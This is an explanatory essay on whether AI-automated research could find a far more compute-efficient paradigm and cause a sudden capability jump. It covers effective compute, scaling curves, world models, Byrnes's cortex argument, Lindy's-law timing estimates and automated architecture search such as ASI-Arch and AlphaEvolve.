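# Automated AI research, a new AI paradigm, and the risk of a sudden capability jump from existing compute

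## The argument and the terms it needs

In writing about the future of AI, a capability jump is a rise in the best AI capability, within weeks or months, that would have taken years on the earlier trend. AI has improved quickly but fairly steadily since about 2020, as companies bought more computing hardware and researchers found somewhat better ways to use it. Forecasters could extrapolate both trends. One possible cause of a jump is a new paradigm, meaning a learning method so different from today's that current trends no longer predict its results. If the new method also got far more out of each chip, its developers could use existing data centres instead of waiting for new ones.

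The full argument adds an opening claim that AI systems would do much of the research, so the discovery could come sooner than with human researchers alone. It also adds a closing claim that the companies involved would then stop putting public trust first and deploy quickly.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of AI that designs better AI to Alan Turing in 1951 and I. J. Good in 1966. AI's practical role in building AI has grown much more recently. At Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, AI systems' share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, by the company's own count.

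### Models, compute and efficiency

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). These networks are long series of simple calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. The newsletter *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reported that OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 models this way to reason at length, using public web data, licensed data, data from users and material from human trainers. OpenAI did not disclose the architecture.

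An architecture specifies which operations a network performs, in what order, and which pieces of information can reach which. Most LLMs build on the transformer, a 2017 design that gives the network direct access to earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The transformer displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a text in order and carries a compressed memory forward. Some models mix architectures. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, covered in *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, combines transformer layers with Mamba-2 layers, which also carry a memory forward. It also uses a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token. So an architecture can change a good deal without anyone calling the result a new paradigm.

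Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed in an August 2026 interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*) that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over 1,000 times as much. Running a finished model also uses compute, usually called inference compute.

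Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, and it has been improving quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the rate at about fourfold a year for individual companies, according to the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. Chan and colleagues use a doubling every 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold a year. The gains are mostly small ones that add up, from changes such as architecture tweaks, cleaner datasets and faster training software.

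### Effective compute

Effective compute rolls hardware and algorithms into one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over some reference method.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, its researchers have a method that reaches the same performance with a quarter of the compute. If they use it to train a new model, again with 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to match it. If the company has also doubled its hardware and uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. People in the field count such gains in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so an eightfold gain is about 0.9 orders of magnitude.

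In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that once AI systems match top human experts, ten times more effective compute would allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and each better by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of ability within a human profession. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4 scored around one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams, with roughly 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. He calls the whole exercise speculative, with very wide error bars. He also estimates that a recent year of AI progress, in hardware and algorithms together, multiplied effective compute by about 15. At that rate, a jump worth two years of progress would multiply it by roughly 225.

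The unit is less precise than it looks, because the multiplier depends on the test. Teaching a model to use a calculator might help it with arithmetic as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, but not help it with translation. There are also different kinds of efficiency. More efficient inference lets a company run more copies of the same model, while more efficient training lets it make a more capable model with the same hardware. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh these different gains.

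### Scaling curves

A scaling curve shows how one method's measured performance changes with training compute. The returns diminish as compute grows. In Ball's simplified example, ten times more compute takes a system from 90% reliability to 99%, and the next tenfold increase takes it from 99% to 99.9%.

A better algorithm moves the curve, so that the same performance takes less compute. If the saving is the same at every scale, one multiplier (the 4 in the example above) describes it completely, but the saving often varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that training with the new algorithm on C/f(C) operations matches training with the old algorithm on C.

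Suppose, for illustration, that f(C) is 2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 50 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried the new algorithm in small experiments would record a twofold saving and could easily move on. The transformer's advantage is likewise relatively small at low training compute and large at high training compute. The opposite can also happen. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat effective compute as algorithmic quality times compute, but add that an algorithm that suits a model the size of GPT-2 might be a bad one for GPT-4.

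A new paradigm here means a learning method whose scaling curve is so far from today's, or shaped so differently, that extrapolating today's curve mispredicts the method's performance. Effective compute can't measure the improvement if no amount of hardware would let the old method match the new one, because the multiplier would then have no finite value.

### The six premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into six claims.

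1. AI systems will do much of AI research. This means that they propose experiments, run them and interpret the results with little human work. The bar is higher than in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, which counts any use of AI that speeds up AI progress as automation. Companies already meet that looser definition.

2. A far more compute-efficient kind of AI is possible. The usual evidence is the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that LLMs learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, measured by the computation a brain has performed by adulthood. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a more modest bet: that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain over the transformer as the transformer was over the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs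 beyond mere scaling*, quotes the remark as a concession by a man who used to mock such talk.

3. Automated research brings the discovery forward. Ball imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 refine the current paradigm and 200 look for new ones. AI systems that write the code and run the experiments would speed up both groups. The premise concerns the 200. Ball himself says that the models of early 2026 rarely came up with great research ideas, though he doubts that they need to if a person with ideas can direct thousands of them.

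4. Existing hardware can be turned to the new method quickly. The standard term for the situation is a compute overhang: hardware that a better algorithm could turn into much more capability than present algorithms do. Scott Alexander gives the historical reason for expecting speed in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. About five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they have now scaled up.

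5. The gains arrive abruptly. A large gain is not enough for this. A hundredfold improvement spread over five years comes to about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than the algorithmic progress the field already has, and nobody would notice a jump.

6. Being first then matters more to AI companies than public trust. A company with a sudden lead, or with a rival who might have one, would deploy quickly and worry about its reputation later. Deployment here includes internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before or without public release. New models often go to work on AI research inside the company before the public sees them, as CSET notes.

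### Which premises depend on which

Only some of the six claims depend on earlier ones. Whether a far more efficient kind of AI is possible (2) is a fact about algorithms and does not depend on how much research AI systems do (1). Automation can bring the discovery of such an AI forward (3) only if (1) and (2) are both true. Even then it might not, because AI systems could be very good at refining transformers but poor at finding a replacement for them.

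Turning existing hardware to the new method (4) assumes that the method exists and runs well on the chips companies own. The abrupt gain (5) depends on this, because if the method needed new kinds of chip, capability would rise only as fast as companies could build new facilities, which would take years. Premise 6 assumes that the jump happens, or at least that companies believe in one.

A jump therefore doesn't require automated researchers. If a human team found the method, and premises 2, 4 and 5 held, capability would still jump. Automation would change when the jump happened, and so how much time everyone else had to prepare. This affects how to estimate the probability of a jump. Suppose each premise has even odds, conditional on the ones it rests on. The chance that all six hold is then 1 in 64, while the chance that 2, 4 and 5 hold is 1 in 8. If someone finds the method in the period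 in question, the probability of a jump is 1 in 8, and multiplying all six premises would understate it by a factor of eight.

Automated research could also speed up AI progress without a new paradigm. In this scenario, called a software intelligence explosion, AI-made software improvements produce accelerating progress on a roughly fixed stock of hardware. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, measured by a ratio called r. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. This route requires premise 1 but not premise 2.

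### Who holds what

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a sudden jump in capability after a discovery by human researchers, with LLMs serving as little more than useful tools along the way. He is the clearest example of someone who expects the jump but thinks automated research will play only a small part in it.

Alexander accepts that the hardware is ready but expects no break in the trend. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm would most likely start wherever LLMs stop working and continue at the same rate.

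Greenblatt expects capabilities to rise more gradually, because a weak version of any new paradigm would come before the strong one, and developers would probably combine the weak version with LLMs in the meantime. He still expects fast progress. His median guess in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview is four or five years' worth of progress in the year after AI systems match the top human experts in AI research.

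Chan and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will greatly accelerate AI progress, though they call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. They list new paradigms, more efficient training, and better synthetic data among the software advances that could contribute, but their argument does not depend on a new paradigm.

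## What counts as a new paradigm, and how often one arrives

AI companies change their training methods all the time, but hardly any of these changes amount to a new paradigm. A new method counts as one if extrapolating the old method's scaling curve would have badly mispredicted the new method's performance.

### Shifts, slopes and ceilings

Suppose performance is a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. The scaling curve is then a straight line:

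score = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a line of this form to estimate algorithmic progress. A better algorithm can raise b, which reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If k is 10, so that ten times as much compute adds ten points, then raising b by five points cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 3, or roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

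A better algorithm can also raise k, which makes the line steeper. Suppose the old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the new one gains 20, and the two are level at 10²¹ FLOP. With 10²² FLOP, the new method matches the old one at 10²³, a tenfold saving. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it matches the old one at 10²⁷, a thousandfold saving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that all progress comes from b. It leaves changes in k to future work, because measuring them requires evidence from very different compute budgets.

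The remaining possibility is that the old method has a ceiling, meaning that its performance levels off below what the new method reaches. Experiments can't confirm a ceiling, because someone could always try a larger training run. People who believe in one are relying on an argument about how the method works, and such arguments have a mixed record in AI.

A much steeper slope or a ceiling makes a method a new paradigm. A constant shift does so only if it is large, and there is no agreed threshold. For an argument about jumps, a sensible threshold is several years of ordinary progress arriving at once. Three years of progress is a factor of 27 at the threefold annual rate quoted earlier, and a factor of 256 at Chan and colleagues' faster rate. A hundredfold saving would therefore meet a three-year threshold at the first rate but not at the second.

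### The transformer and what followed it

The transformer counts as a new paradigm because its advantage over the LSTM grew with model size. Its performance improved more steeply with scale, so extrapolating from LSTM results in 2017 would have been further off for each larger model.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also finds a growing advantage for "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. Few people would call that a new paradigm, because the same kind of network was learning the same task in the same way. A growing advantage by itself therefore doesn't show whether the cause is a better training recipe or a new kind of learning system. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting, since a large enough gain from either would make extrapolations from past trends wrong.

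Mixture-of-experts does not count as a new paradigm, because developers built it into ordinary transformers and the improvement looks like a shift of the existing scaling curve, though the compute it saves may vary with scale.

Reasoning models are harder to classify. Much of their reinforcement learning uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, credits this training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. A forecast based only on the compute spent on next-token prediction would have been too low on mathematics. It would have been more accurate on tasks without checkable answers, and most of what these models know still comes from text. Whether they count as a new paradigm therefore depends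 on the test, and on whether the compute axis includes the reinforcement learning and the long reasoning at inference.

Continual learning means learning from experience after the main training has ended. Today's LLMs can keep notes, but their weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) stay fixed after training. In the discussion published with *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a reader suggests working around this by having a million copies of one model each gather a week of experience, then having the developer train the next model on all of it a month later. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long. He expects that the model would make mistakes, that training on them would lock them in, and that further mistakes would build on those.

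In the limit of very many samples, a model learns nothing from training on its own unfiltered output. Suppose it assigns probability p(x) to each possible text x. Training on its samples minimises the average of −log q(x) over distributions q, with x drawn from p, and the minimum is at q = p. Improvement therefore has to come from something that separates good outputs from bad ones. Another reader points out that agents doing real work would get that information from experiments and human reviewers.

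Several methods might provide continual learning. If periodic retraining on filtered experience is enough, LLMs will have acquired the ability without a new paradigm. An algorithm that learned reliably on the job from a handful of examples, as people do, would probably count as one.

### World models and the other alternatives

The best-funded attempts to replace LLMs mostly involve world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build them. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), uses an encoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers. A predictor then predicts the list for the next image, given the action taken, and training compares this prediction with the encoding of the actual next image. The system doesn't have to generate the next image,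 so it can ignore unpredictable details. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites work that attributes JEPA's usefulness for planning to this combination of actions and compressed predictions.

The design has a well-known weakness called collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same code, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and four co-authors released in March 2026, counters this by pushing the codes towards a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. According to Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*, the model has 15 million parameters, trains on one GPU in a few hours and succeeds on 86% to 96% of attempts at tasks such as simulated robotic manipulation. It takes 0.98 seconds to plan, compared with 47 seconds for the earlier world model DINO-WM.

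Those are good results against another world model, but *楊立昆對了*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, notes that LeWorldModel plans only about five steps ahead and that its makers have tried it only in simulation. A language model thousands of times larger does entirely different work, so the difference in size doesn't show which method scales better.

*Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (Tech Times, 2026) reports on a paper by Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero about when this kind of training recovers the real variables behind an image, such as an object's position and velocity. They proved that it does so, up to a rotation, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data cover the possibilities evenly. They also tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly when the data were evenly spread (R² of about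 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a problem for robotics, because useful robots spend most of their time pursuing goals.

To judge any of this by the definition, one needs results at several scales. Two papers from October 2026 give a little of that, and it is mixed:

- The team behind *RoboJEPA* (2026) began by training larger and larger predictors on top of V-JEPA 2, an encoder from Meta. Beyond a certain size the predictor often collapsed, and adding data often made training unstable. The team suspects the features this encoder computes, so the fault may not lie with JEPA in general.
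- *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests a related idea, which is to train the compressed codes of a video model so that they are easy to predict. On unfamiliar scenes this helped at both model sizes tried. On familiar ones the effect was mixed in the smaller model and negative in the larger. There was only one training run for each combination, so this is thin evidence, but a new paradigm should show the opposite pattern.

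A bolder claim followed on 29 October. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that LeCun and Balestriero say they have shown that a small model well supplied with data represents the world better than an LLM 660 times its size. If the result holds up, it is the most relevant so far, but a finished model's size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

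LeCun's more general argument is about data. In an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* covered on 30 November, he estimates that all publicly available text comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 100 terabytes, and that a four-year-old has received about the same amount through the optic nerve, at about 2 megabytes a second over some 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. The arithmetic is right, but much of what a child sees is repetition, and a byte of video is less useful than a byte of text. Even if text is too narrow, the remedy might be to train existing architectures on more video.

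When LeCun's company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, it had neither a product nor a research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The article does describe VL-JEPA, which LeCun and some of his future staff had published in December 2025. The model reportedly matches slightly larger vision-language models with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a useful but ordinary efficiency gain. Work has continued at New York University, where LeCun also teaches. The world model described in NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) does continual learning on a small scale, adjusting while it plans when, for example, an object turns out lighter than expected.

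The other programmes appear to be at an earlier stage, based on Transformer's July 2026 survey. The head of Odyssey, a world-model startup, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence but has no product yet. He wants systems that learn entirely from their own trial and error, as his AlphaZero did with chess. Unreasonable Labs combines LLMs with explicit symbolic reasoning. The company says its system proposed a butterfly-wing lattice for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light, but Transformer's journalists got a similar answer when they gave the problem to an ordinary LLM.

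None of these programmes has yet published a scaling curve that overtakes that of LLMs on tasks LLMs do well. That isn't strong evidence against them, since the transformer's advantage was also small at small scale.

### The argument from the human cortex

Although no candidate has proved itself, Byrnes argues from the brain that a much better method exists. His reasoning is that people start companies and invent sciences without a more capable species keeping them on track, so some learning algorithm can do these things. He locates this algorithm mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells. He thinks the cortex starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it knows.

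Byrnes gives two reasons to think that the algorithm is fairly simple. First, the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome, which is small. Second, the brain's design changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people with much the same design went on to invent farming and rockets, which natural selection can't have prepared them for. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories exist, and the ones people have simulated do nothing of practical use. Byrnes infers that an important learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

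The brain-like AI that Byrnes describes would easily count as a new paradigm under the definition, because he thinks it would do things LLMs never will and need far less compute. He doesn't try to prove the claim about LLMs. In the *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from 2026, he withdraws his earlier prediction that LLMs would "plateau" and says that, if pressed, he would have guessed they'd be less capable than they are. He now says LLMs will never match a human brain along some dimensions, chiefly on work unlike anything in their training data. This claim is harder to refute, because it could be true even if LLMs keep improving at almost everything.

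The cortex argument establishes that efficient general learning is physically possible, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or very different from existing methods. Greenblatt thinks the brain looks far more complicated than an LLM, and even a small genome has room for a great many separate tricks. Several recent architectures, including Mamba, roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it. Some of Byrnes's critics take this as a sign that all learning systems, including the cortex, run into the same limits. Others reply that the shared limit might come from the general approach these architectures share.

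A more commercial objection is that if a much better method existed, somebody would already have found it, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then arrive suddenly, but he lists some exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a redesigned baseball bat that caught on in 2025. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Its solution might be short and elegant but still very hard to find.

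The suitcase is a weak comparison, because nobody was spending billions on luggage research. But most of the money in AI goes into improving LLMs rather than looking for replacements. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. That may be too strong, since OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Still, if a method works well only at large scale, researchers without the compute to try it could have missed it. The failure to find a replacement so far is some evidence that there isn't one, though less than the industry's total spending would suggest.

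According to Transformer, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis has said there is about a 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" needed for human-level AI are still missing.

### How long until the next one

In May 2026, Alexander made an estimate that needs no theory of intelligence. He used Lindy's law, the rule that we should expect a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He presents it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* as a default for cases of real ignorance.

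The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two paradigm shifts. If the gap lasts T years and the last shift was t years ago, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait for the next shift is longer than x years if T is greater than t + x, which is the same as t/T being less than t/(t + x). So the chance of waiting more than x years is t/(t + x).

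The formula gives a median wait of t and a 25th percentile of t/3, where t is the time since the last new paradigm. Alexander counts nine years since the transformer and sixteen since modern deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), which he dates to 2010.

| A shift as big as | Years since the last | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
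| the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

He is arguing against people who say that human-level AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. On these numbers, they should still allow a 25% chance that the new paradigm arrives within three to five years. The wait could also be very long, as the last column shows. The distribution has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite.

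Past gaps between landmarks can neither support nor refute the rule, because in any gap the median forecast is too short during the first half and too long during the second. Alexander's list, for example, has no landmark between 1967, when multi-layer networks appeared, and 2010. The rule would have given a median of three more years in 1970, when the true wait was forty, and forty-two more years in 2009, when the true wait was one.

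The estimate depends heavily on which landmarks count as new paradigms. Alexander lists six, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. Someone who considers reasoning models a big enough shift would count from 2024 and get a median wait of two years, with a 25% chance of a new paradigm within eight months. The list was also chosen in hindsight and includes only steps that led to LLMs. It leaves out advances in other lines of research, such as AlphaZero, that may matter more to the next paradigm.

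Alexander regards his figures as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will add to it. But he also thinks the leading companies won't pursue new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. If he is right about that, much of the extra effort is not going into new paradigms, and the wait could be longer than the rule implies.

People also date the start of a paradigm in hindsight. The 2017 transformer paper became a landmark because of what people later built with the design. If a small-scale paper already describes the transformer's successor, the timing of the next paradigm depends on when someone notices that paper and tests the idea with enough compute.

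## How AI systems search for better architectures, and whether they could find a new paradigm

AI systems now design and test thousands of new neural network architectures. Their best-documented discoveries all improve known families of models. People disagree about whether these systems could also find a new paradigm, and the answer depends a good deal on how the search scores candidate architectures.

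### The search loop

In the older kind of automated design, called neural architecture search, a program chose among building blocks that people had specified in advance. An LLM can write code for any design it can describe, so the search no longer needs a fixed menu. The loop usually goes like this:

1. An LLM reads the code and results of some earlier designs and proposes a change to one of them.
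2. It turns the proposal into a working program.
3. The system trains a small model with the new design, because a full-sized one would cost too much.
4. It scores the model against a baseline, which is an established design trained in the same way.
5. It stores the code, the score and a short analysis of what helped or hurt.
6. It starts again, usually from one of the designs with the best scores.

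This is a form of evolution in which an LLM's suggestions replace random mutation. The search keeps the designs that score best, so if the test uses small models and short training runs, it will select designs that do well under those conditions.

### ASI-Arch

The ASI-Arch system follows this loop closely. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) presented it in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* as the first "artificial superintelligence for AI research", a much bigger claim than their results support.

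ASI-Arch searches for better forms of linear attention. In a transformer, attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. Human researchers had already developed several versions, and ASI-Arch started from one called DeltaNet, which updates its memory by correcting what it has already stored.

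Three LLM-based agents share the work. For each trial, the system picks a parent design at random from the ten best so far, plus four others ranked 11 to 50 as examples. The "Researcher" agent writes a rationale and the code for a modified version. Another LLM compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-repeats, and a code check ensures the model can't use the tokens it is supposed to predict. The "Engineer" trains the model, and if the program crashes, it reads the error log and fixes the code. The "Analyst" then compares the result with those of the design's closest relatives to work out which part caused the difference. It also looks up relevant advice in a set of notes that an LLM extracted from nearly 100 human papers on linear attention.

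The score, or fitness, is an average of three parts:

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

Here Δloss is the improvement over DeltaNet in predicting text, and Δbenchmark is the improvement on a set of standard tests. σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so one extreme result can't dominate. The last term is another LLM's rating of the design, including its novelty and complexity, on the same scale.

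ASI-Arch ran 1,773 trials on models with about 20 million parameters (adjustable numbers), using around 10,000 GPU-hours. About three quarters of the designs (1,350) beat DeltaNet on both loss and tests. The researchers then trained about 400 of these at 340 million parameters, using another 10,000 GPU-hours, and counted 106 as state of the art. They trained five of the 106 for longer, on 15 billion tokens.

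| Design | Origin | Average score on eight language and common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet (best of the five) | ASI-Arch | 48.5% |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (lowest of the five) | ASI-Arch | 48.2% |
| Mamba-2 | human | 47.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet | human | 47.3% |
| DeltaNet | human | 46.5% |

The best design beat the strongest human design by 0.7 points. The comparison included no transformer, so it doesn't show whether any of these designs would be worth using instead of one.

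All five finalists refine linear attention. They keep DeltaNet's memory and add parallel routes around it, such as a direct copy of the input or a filter over nearby tokens, with learned gates that control how much each route contributes. This is competent engineering, and human researchers in the field do the same kind of work.

The results at two sizes also allow a rough check for the growing advantage that a new paradigm should have. At 20 million parameters, the loss of one finalist, ContentSharpRouter, was 0.26 lower than Gated DeltaNet's. At 340 million it was 0.05 lower. The gap shrank for nearly all the listed designs. Differences in loss don't translate directly into compute saved, and many designs gained more on test scores at the larger size. But the small models' test scores are noisy, because each test used only 500 questions. On this evidence, the advantage isn't growing in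 the way the transformer's did.

Liu and colleagues also claim a "scaling law for scientific discovery". They plot the running total of state-of-the-art designs against the compute used and get roughly a straight line, at about one design per 190 GPU-hours. But the total would also grow in a straight line, on average, if every trial had the same chance of beating a fixed threshold. The plot shows that the system hadn't run out of variations on DeltaNet, but not that later designs were better than earlier ones or that more compute would eventually produce a different kind of design.

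The group has since revised the paper and retitled it *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The number of trials is unchanged, but there are now 105 successful designs. The revision includes models with 1.3 billion parameters and figures for speed and memory use, which matter because extra routes through a network take extra computation. It also includes tests of whether the designs transfer to other architecture families. A component that works in several families is more useful than one that suits only DeltaNet, but it is still an addition to existing families.

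The group also used an LLM to trace the ideas in the designs to their sources. It classified only 6.6% of the ideas in the top designs as original, and attributed the rest to human papers or to the system's analysis of its own experiments. An LLM's classification is weak evidence of where an idea came from, but these results are consistent with the designs themselves.

ASI-Arch would have thrown away a design that was dramatically better in small models, which matters more for whether it could find a new paradigm than any of these results. It discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline, on the assumption that a bug has leaked the answers to the model. This rule is sensible, because such bugs are far more common than breakthroughs. The baseline, DeltaNet, had a loss of 4.57 at the small size, so the cut-off was about 4.12, and the top designs reached about 4.3.

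A design whose advantage appeared only in large models would also have scored too low to survive. The largest runs in the first version used about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Training GPT-3 took 10,000 times as much.

### AlphaEvolve and the results of 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better programs of almost any kind. The user supplies a problem description, a starting program (often a naive one) and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. The system keeps a population of programs, and Gemini models repeatedly modify the better ones, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

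In the best-known result, the system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). This made one kernel, a small program that runs a particular operation on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures together imply that even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5% of training time. If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%, less time. For that to save 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. At the threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress, a 1% saving equals about three days of that progress. The saving is valuable to a company that spends billions on training, and many such savings add up, but this one did not change Gemini's architecture or its way of learning.

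A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while also improving the model's quality. At the threefold yearly rate, a doubling equals more than seven months of progress. Klarna had probably optimised its model less thoroughly than Google had optimised Gemini, which left more room for improvement. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that Google included in its next generation of AI chips. Google's announcement also credits the system with progress on "neural network building blocks" but gives no details. The AI gains it does describe all make existing kinds of model or chip more efficient or more accurate.

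Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects similar results in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This is rapid progress at rewriting code, but the task has a clear score and the goal is to do the same training faster.

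### Could the search leave the family?

One reason to think AI systems could find a new paradigm is that it may not require any new techniques. The transformer didn't require any. Attention had been used since 2014 in translation models that read text in order, and the 2017 design kept attention but removed the in-order reading. An LLM has read about far more techniques than any one person has, and a system that runs thousands of trials can test combinations that nobody has had time to try.

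Sankaralingam (2026), who works at Nvidia, goes further in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* and claims that reasoning models are more likely than human architects to discover paradigm shifts. He is writing about computer chips, so the claim applies to neural networks only by analogy. He argues that past shifts in chip design came from borrowing across fields. For example, systolic arrays, which pass data rhythmically through a grid of simple units, applied ideas from signal processing. He says human specialists rarely know enough fields to make such connections systematically, while LLMs contain some knowledge of all of them.

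To test whether LLMs can invent mechanisms, he had one LLM extract the problem from the opening pages of each of 95 recent chip papers. A second LLM proposed five solutions to each problem, and a third compared them with the published solution. The third LLM rated 471 of the 475 proposals as viable. About half matched the published mechanism, and the rest differed. His paper also reports 165 runs with 32% exact matches for what seems to be the same test, which makes the results less trustworthy. An LLM's judgement that a design is viable is also much weaker evidence than a working chip.

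In the test, human researchers also chose the problem and gave it to the LLM already well defined. Sankaralingam concludes that formulating the problem is the scarce skill. If he is right, his results support automated search within a paradigm better than they support his claim about paradigm shifts, because much of a paradigm shift is recognizing that the field has been working on the wrong problem. He acknowledges that the most radical changes, such as quantum computing, may need physical insights that can't come from reasoning about ordinary chips.

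Byrnes, who sees LLMs as useful tools for human researchers, takes nearly the opposite view. Inventing a new kind of learning algorithm would be a clear example of the work he thinks LLMs will never do as well as people, because the algorithm would be unlike anything in their training data. But if the successor to LLMs recombines existing ideas, as the transformer did, it may be closer to the training data than he supposes.

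Clark is more optimistic about automation than Byrnes, but he too thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas". He points to Move 37, a move by DeepMind's AlphaGo program in 2016 that no human expert would have played. He notes that nothing more impressive has replaced it as the standard example of machine insight in the ten years since, and he counts this as weak evidence against AI creativity. Liu and colleagues compare their own designs to Move 37, which makes the designs sound more impressive than they are.

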